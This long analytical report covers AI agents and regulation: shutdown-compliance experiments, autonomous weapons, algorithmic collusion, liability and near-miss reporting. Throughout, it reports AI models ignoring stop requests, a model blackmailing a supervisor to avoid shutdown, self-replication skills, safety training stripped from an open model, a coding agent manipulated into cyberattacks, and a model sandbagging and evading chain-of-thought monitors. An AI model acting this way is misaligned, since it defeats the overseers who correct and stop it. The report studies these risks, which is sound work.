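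A larger experiment in October 2026, *ShutdownMod*, covered a wider range of tasks. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, including real sessions with software developers. They tested seven models with six versions of the request, including a direct order and requests that cited an emergency elsewhere or a nearly exhausted budget. They placed each version at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 50 from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 trials. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

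The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials in one collection, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in the third, Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature system, and another in which they hid a fake stop request in a file or database that the agent read. In that last test, the correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a fake request, without it |
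|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

All of these figures are for Terminal-Bench 2. Without the signature, a model that readily obeyed its operator was often easy for a stranger to stop too. This could be a serious weakness in an agent that monitors a hospital's computers, because an attacker could switch it off with a line of text.

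The signature system helped most of the models, but it also gave them a clear list of permitted responses, which may explain part of the improvement. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In some of their explanations, the models put the unfinished task first. In another trial, Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop and chose the wrong response, "defer", so some of the apparent resistance was confusion.

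Low rates can still matter in a large group of agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop request, about four would be expected to keep going, compared with about 140 at 11.7%. In 77% of the failures in the tests without signatures, the agent carried on with its task without refusing. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

How an agent responds to a request to stop should not matter if the operator can end the program from outside. Biyani and colleagues measured only responses to a request, not whether an outside switch would work. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends shutdown mechanisms that are outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. But a person still has to decide to use the switch, and an agent might influence that decision. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude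 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was artificial, but Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would rate an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

### Copies that the switch doesn't reach

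An outside switch would also fail if the agent had copied itself to a computer the operator didn't control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the separate skills a model would need to do this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates in controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI judged at the time that a model was unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

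The two findings are compatible, because copying itself would require a model to succeed at several steps in a row. With five independent steps and a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

At 90% per step, it would complete the whole sequence about 59% of the time. A moderate improvement in the separate skills could therefore greatly increase the chance of overall success. Real defenders would also try to interfere, which a controlled test may not capture. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so AISI's reassuring judgement needs regular retesting.

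### What people can reliably stop today

People can reliably stop fixed industrial robots if the emergency stop works and someone can reach it. They can also reliably stop trading programs if every order has to pass a check that the program can't change, although the firm still has to deal with what it has already bought or sold.

An operator can usually halt a driverless car, and a company can withdraw its whole fleet from service, but neither can guarantee that every car will stop somewhere harmless. Drones and walking robots depend even more on stopping in a controlled way, so a fault in the system that lands or balances them can make the stop itself dangerous.

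An operator can stop an AI agent fairly reliably if the agent runs on computers the operator controls, has no access to other systems, and can be shut off by a switch outside the agent. Many useful agents need much more access. If an agent has passwords, can start other programs or has copied data elsewhere, stopping the original program may not stop the harm. And in the Medicare case, OpenAI had no reason to use a switch until it found the breach weeks later.

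Few laws require companies to solve these problems. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules and guidance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. A regulator could begin with an unannounced drill. It would order a company to stop a sample of its robots or agents, time how long that takes, and check where each one ends up and whether anything is still running.

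## Which serious harms fall outside these rules?

A regulator can order a stopping drill only from a company under its authority. The rules for robots, cars and software agents mostly bind companies that sell to civilians, and they mostly respond to defects. They do little to restrain armies, criminals, or a pricing program that overcharges people without malfunctioning. And if a regulated product causes a large enough disaster, its maker won't be able to pay for the damage.

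### Weapons

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a railway, the railway's use can still fall under the Act because it isn't for one of those purposes. Police and intelligence work is harder to classify because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security is difficult to separate from public security in practice.

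Robot standards have a similar gap. ISO's robotics committee covers robotics "excluding toys and military applications". Part 1 of ISO 10218 also excludes law enforcement, according to iTeh, a standards retailer. European standards bodies adopt ISO's texts as their own, according to the Irish body NSAI, so these limits carry over into Europe. The EU's Machinery Regulation separately excludes weapons.

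*Recital 24* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies excluding defence on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework. This reason is less convincing because international law has no specific rules for autonomous weapons.

The US military's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by the Harvard Human Rights Clinic. The 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the previous edition never used the phrase "human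 in the loop". A commander who releases a weapon over an area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then picks every target.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. A change to its algorithms beyond what the officials approved requires both approvals again. NHTSA has no comparable power over a driverless car's software updates, so the military's rule is stricter on paper.

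The directive's exemptions are broad, though. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities or mines, and some weapons skip the senior review, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed vehicle. Patriot air-defence batteries work in roughly this way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The US Defense Science Board later reviewed the system's performance and found that it operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Supervisors who miss rare faults have the same problem, but the Patriot crews also had only moments to decide.

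Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it. A defence official later declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the reviews were secret. The directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, the police or border guards, because it binds only the Department of Defense.

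The policy may soon change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine was describing future systems. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are already working to deadlines for it.

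International talks have moved more slowly. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of the year.

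Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. Negotiators would also have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes how people still dispute this even within American policy.

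International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This fills the legal gap in principle, but it doesn't create an outside body to approve weapons, receive reports of their mistakes or order repairs. If an army released 5,000 drones in one night and a shared fault gave each a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, about 50 would do so, possibly before anyone had reviewed the first strike. The army would have reasons to fix the fault, but also reasons to keep it secret.

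### Owners who want to do harm

Product-safety law is designed for manufacturers who want to sell legally and users who want to avoid accidents. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the term covers readily predictable human behaviour, such as reaching past a guard to save time. These rules are not designed to stop someone who buys a delivery robot to carry a bomb, and better brakes and a clearer manual would only help the attacker.

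Manufacturers can still make some crimes harder. For years, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, blocked its drones from entering restricted airspace, such as around airports, unless the pilot unlocked the zone. In January 2025, it replaced this block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. No American law had required the block, so DJI was free to remove it. A legal requirement would probably stop careless pilots and some criminals, but not anyone who can modify a drone's software or build one from parts.

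A company has much more control over an agent that runs on its own computers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had divided the job into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. A few intrusions had already succeeded, but Anthropic was able to detect the activity, close the accounts and warn the organisations affected.

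Nobody can monitor or shut off every copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numerical weights for anyone to download, run and change. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and left its general abilities largely intact. If a criminal does this, the developer can't see what the model is doing and has no account to close. A recall wouldn't work either, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have.

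Several provisions of the AI Act widen this gap. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its prohibitions or have to meet its transparency rules. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have the duties of a business user. The Act puts separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which is far more than a $200 modification uses.

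Even if the Act covered the criminal, a duty to keep logs would hardly stop someone already planning a serious crime. Regulation is useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, when the developer can still remove the safeguards itself, test what the model can then do, and withhold the weights if the model is too dangerous. After publication, prevention mostly depends on others, such as a hospital that repairs a weakness in its network or a chemical supplier that checks its customers.

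Criminal law covers almost all the serious harms that these rules leave out, because fraud, computer intrusion and murder are crimes whatever tool the offender uses. But it is much less effective at preventing them, because police have to identify and reach the offender. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who works for a hostile government or expects to die in the attack.

### Economic harm without a malfunction

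Some programs could cause large losses without breaking any rule or doing anything their owners would call a fault. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing algorithms.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing companies that sold similar products. In each round, each company's program chose one of 15 prices. The programs started with no information about the market and recorded how profitable each price was, given both companies' prices in the previous round. They usually chose the price that looked best so far, but sometimes tried another at random. The programs couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't instruct them to cooperate.

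The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If two companies would each earn $100 by competing and $150 by acting together as a monopoly, a profit of $142.50 is 85% of the possible gain. A typical experiment with two companies produced roughly this result. Adding competitors reduced the share, but only to 64% with three companies and 56% with four.

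High prices alone could have meant that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is also how human cartels hold together.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in simulated financial markets. Their trading programs had private information about what an asset was worth. Buying aggressively on that information pushes the price up and uses up the opportunity, so traders earn more if they all hold back. When prices weren't too noisy, the programs learned to hold back and to punish a rival that seemed to trade too much. In noisier markets they couldn't detect such a rival, but they still held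 back, because a few unlucky losses had taught all of them to avoid aggressive trades. The paper calls this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of what the programs knew.

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work this way. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. The simulated market also stayed much the same, while real companies face new rivals, changing costs and customers who leave. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) also found that prices came out much closer to the competitive level when the programs were designed to learn from the prices they hadn't charged as well as the ones they had.

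The objection about speed has become weaker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices in a similar market, and the models reached high prices within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, though none of the instructions mentioned collusion. Outside the laboratory, Assad and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted it, but didn't change if only one had. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

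Safety rules miss this kind of harm because every price is plausible and no customer has an accident to report. Competition law fills only part of the gap. American and European law prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but usually allow companies to react to each other's public prices. The authorities have a stronger case when competitors share a tool or confidential data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords based partly on their competitors' private data. A settlement proposed in 2025 would restrict the use of such data, but it wouldn't help against two separate programs that learned from public prices alone.

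If software raised prices by 5% in markets worth $500 billion a year, customers would together overpay by about $25 billion a year. But an authority that found the problem could order a change, and prices could fall again, so this is far from an irreversible disaster.

Job losses don't require a malfunction either, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no general collapse in employment. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, which may help explain why more companies haven't replaced their staff. Employment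 law would cover only some of the damage. In the United States, most employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to give notice when they decide not to hire beginners. Unemployment benefits and retraining can help afterwards, but people looking for a first job often don't qualify for the benefits.

### Losses too large to compensate

Liability is the last safeguard when prevention fails. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

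The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a company can be liable for a driver-assistance system even when the driver was plainly careless. But the verdict took more than six years, during which Tesla sold millions of cars. The $243 million total was about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue.

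Europe is making such claims easier. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, for products sold after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively hard to prove. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects they introduce through updates.

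The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a family that overpaid because of a pricing algorithm couldn't claim compensation under it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but this is of little use against an anonymous criminal using a modified model.

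The most serious limit has nothing to do with how these laws are written. Damages can exceed a company's assets, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets and no insurance causes $50 billion of harm. Even if the victims win every case and take everything the firm owns, it bears at most 2% of the loss:

$1 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2%

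This also distorts the firm's decisions before any disaster happens. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance each year, and a safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an expected $250 million of harm a year. But the firm can lose only $1 billion, so it saves an expected $5 million a year. If money is its only reason to be careful, it won't buy the safeguard.

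Compulsory insurance can correct some of this. Suppose the law requires the same firm to carry $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly its expected cost. The premium is $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The firm now buys the safeguard, because spending $20 million on it saves $50 million in premiums, even though $39 billion of the harm would still be uncompensated.

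This only works if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but there are no claims records for disasters that have never happened. A fault shared by thousands of customers could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, which would be hard for an insurer to survive. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities.

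Nuclear power offers a partial model. American law requires the owner of each large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. This also gives each owner a reason to care how well the others run their plants. AI developers have no equivalent pool. Even one of that size would cover only about a third of a $50 billion loss, and the rest would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. Public disaster relief would cover part of the victims' losses, but it would not make the developer more careful.

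In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that companies should pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If an accident cost $5 million but had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $50 billion disaster, the company would owe about $50 million more. It could pay that amount, and it would have a strong reason to avoid such risks. However, a court would struggle to estimate that probability, and the method works only if a dangerous system causes a small accident before a catastrophic one.

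## Do small accidents give warning of the worst ones?

Like Weil's proposal, incident reports and recalls depend on small accidents happening before catastrophic ones. If small accidents usually come first and people can learn from them, a regulator that investigates every crash and near miss can make even very large disasters less likely. But a company could handle a hundred small accidents well and learn nothing about how to prevent a catastrophic one.

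### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington, D.C., descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential system for reporting such mistakes. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

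Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold drop, with the risk halving roughly every nine years. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* reports that the United States now has less than one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours, and credits the detailed investigation of every crash.

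Reporting deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, because engines, radar and cockpit warnings improved too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the designers of air traffic control deliberately divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

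Aviation has two other advantages that advanced AI may lack. Even the worst crash leaves the rest of the industry intact to learn from it, and an airliner performs the same whether or not anyone is watching.

### The case that harm will come gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for learning as we go in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument about accidents has roughly four premises:

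1. AI does most of its harm when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops a better model.
2. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, and first want to see it work in less important tasks.
3. A system with a dangerous flaw will reveal it in those less important tasks.
4. People will then repair the system, or stop using it, before they give it more power.

Harm will mostly grow slowly enough for people to correct its causes. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

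Premise 3 is the most contested, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows why. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. The flaw went unnoticed until the tool was used on patients, but people did then discover it, and the damage was limited.

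A system might also hide a flaw by behaving well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and although better AI makes deception easier, it also helps developers detect it. This is a reasonable hope, but the argument holds only if detection keeps up with deception.

Premise 1 looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during training and tests. Slow adoption can't protect anyone from a system that does damage before customers adopt it. Premise 4 also looks weaker in some cases. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators were slow to act on social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause.

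The argument also excludes military AI, and the same two researchers note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that they will stay gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are so hard to identify in advance that they favor resilience over restrictions on who may build or release powerful models. Resilience means preparing to limit damage whatever its source, for instance by securing hospital computers, screening orders for synthetic DNA and requiring reports of adverse events. They also argue that restrictions would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one weakness could affect all those products. Computer worms exploited a similar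 dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Resilience is worthwhile against harms that society can survive, although Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on it has been underwhelming. It helps much less against an irreversible loss of control. They call that risk speculative, meaning that research might show it to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. But the astronomers needed further measurements before they could stop worrying, and nobody yet has an equally convincing measurement for AI.

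### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a much more pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), the accident resulted from four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to. Over half of the reactor's core melted. All of it might have melted if somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't realised what was happening.

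The plant therefore had warnings about most of the parts but not about the combination. A system with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four, so nobody could test them all or wait for each to cause a minor accident first. Perrow's argument can be set out like this:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, its operators and its safety devices.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody anticipated.
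3. In a tightly coupled system, where each part quickly affects the next, trouble spreads before people understand it.
4. Additional safety devices make the system more complex, so they can't remove the danger and may increase it.

If all four are true, systems that are complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have occasional serious accidents. Perrow concludes that people should redesign, scale back or abandon such systems if an accident could kill hundreds at once.

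Dulac and colleagues accept most of this but reject premise 4. They agree that backup equipment can be dangerous. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system simpler, replace a hazardous material, or separate parts that don't need to affect each other. They also don't have to predict every accident, because some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

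This seems the better view, and it means regulators should look for more than broken parts in small accidents, because in some accidents nothing breaks. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from its unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software worked as their designers intended. Groups of AI agents that give each other tasks can fail in the same way. Limiting which agents can affect each other would be safer than adding another agent to watch them.

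Perrow's own examples also give some support to ordinary prevention. He attributes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes rather than unforeseeable combinations of small failures. Computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed isolated, which he takes as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

Even avoidable disasters can follow a long series of misleading near misses. The gas leak at Bhopal, in India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None were, because the wind, the number of people nearby or some other condition was different. Seventeen releases without a catastrophe are too few to show that such releases are rarely disastrous. Even if each had a 16% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be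 about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17.

Officials can misread the evidence too. American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had an accident similar to Bhopal's, though much less severe. Afterwards, they called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Perrow points out that investigators usually blame the conditions they find at the scene without checking how many other plants have the same conditions and no accident. Similarly, NHTSA's crash reports lack mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate crash rates.

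### The argument that there is no second try

Perrow assumes that people will still be around to investigate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt even this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion, reproduces a central part of their case, which amounts to this:

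1. Companies will eventually build AI that could kill everyone, or permanently take control, if it tried.
2. Until then, they can test their methods of controlling AI only on systems that couldn't succeed.
3. Good results from those tests may not carry over, because the later system has an option that the earlier ones lacked.
4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them.

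The methods would therefore have to work the first time. To explain premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you want to make your co-worker Bob dictator of your country and first test him as mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave perfectly because the townspeople can still remove him, so you would learn little from the test about what he would do with an army.

Critics dispute several of these premises. Lawfare regards it as an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed, how hard it is to make AI share its developers' aims, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The most useful objection in the online discussion is mainly about premise 3 and comes from an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI act as its developers intend. The researcher argues that there will be many generations of Bobs, with gradually increasing responsibilities. The danger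 would stay invisible only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that people would see failures of increasing size. People might explain those failures away, the researcher concedes, but humanity would then have missed many chances.

This objection shows that some warning is likely, but not that developers can learn everything they need from failures people survive. Suppose that each new generation of AI has an independent 5% chance of escaping the methods that controlled the previous one. While the systems are weak, developers can learn from each escape. Once the systems are strong enough to take over, people can't recover from an escape, and ten such generations would have about a 40% chance of at least one. If developers had learned enough from the early failures to reduce the chance to 0.1%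 per generation, the total would be about 1%.

The disagreement is largely about how much the early lessons reduce the later risk. The alignment researcher expects a large reduction, because the systems change little from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the risk to jump when an AI first has a realistic chance of success. Nobody can test this directly in advance, which is a good reason not to treat a growing record of well-handled incidents as proof of safety.

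### Warnings that people don't use

A small accident only helps if people understand what caused it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line had probably started it and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast NASA's response with that of AI companies, which usually retrain a misbehaving model until the misbehaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

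They overstate this contrast a little. METR worked out from the agents' messages why they had probably attacked Hugging Face. But explaining what an agent was trying to do doesn't identify the part of the model responsible, so the developer may not know whether retraining has removed the problem or only its most visible form.

People also have to agree that an event is a warning, and some may see only a minor bug. A commenter on *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue for building better AI even faster to defend against the next attack. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers possible disasters such as an AI-caused pandemic, and concludes that perhaps no warning will lead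 to an adequate response.

The Medicare breach is some evidence against this pessimism, because it did little damage but still prompted Australia's plan for a new regulator. However, the plan isn't law yet, and the warning was easy to recognise because an identifiable company's agent had entered a government website.

### Systems that behave differently when someone is watching

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars. Regulators had learned almost nothing about the cars' real emissions from years of good test results.

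Volkswagen's engineers wrote that deception into the software. An AI model may learn to recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, without anybody intending it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. This makes a good test result harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the model misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it.

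How much harder depends on how often a model recognises the test. By the same calculation used for miles without a death, 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. That assumes it behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose instead that it always behaves well when it recognises a test:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
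|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 20.6% | about 2,380 | 0.13% |
| 95% | 150 | 2.0% |

If a model recognises 20.6% of its tests as tests, little information is lost, but if it recognises 95%, it could be 20 times as dangerous as the test results indicate. The underestimate could be larger at any given recognition rate, because tests of the most dangerous behaviour often use contrived situations, which a model may recognise most easily.

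Near-miss reports from ordinary use have a similar weakness. The number of reports is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that somebody detects, so reports can fall because detection got worse. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's serious misbehaviour and 40% of the next model's, reports will halve even if both models behave equally badly, and a regulator would normally assume that there were fewer near misses.

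OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers check a model's chain of thought, the working it writes down before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

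Astra may still be better behaved. It evaded the monitors mostly when OpenAI instructed it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often. But an outsider can't tell how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour and how much from weaker detection. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

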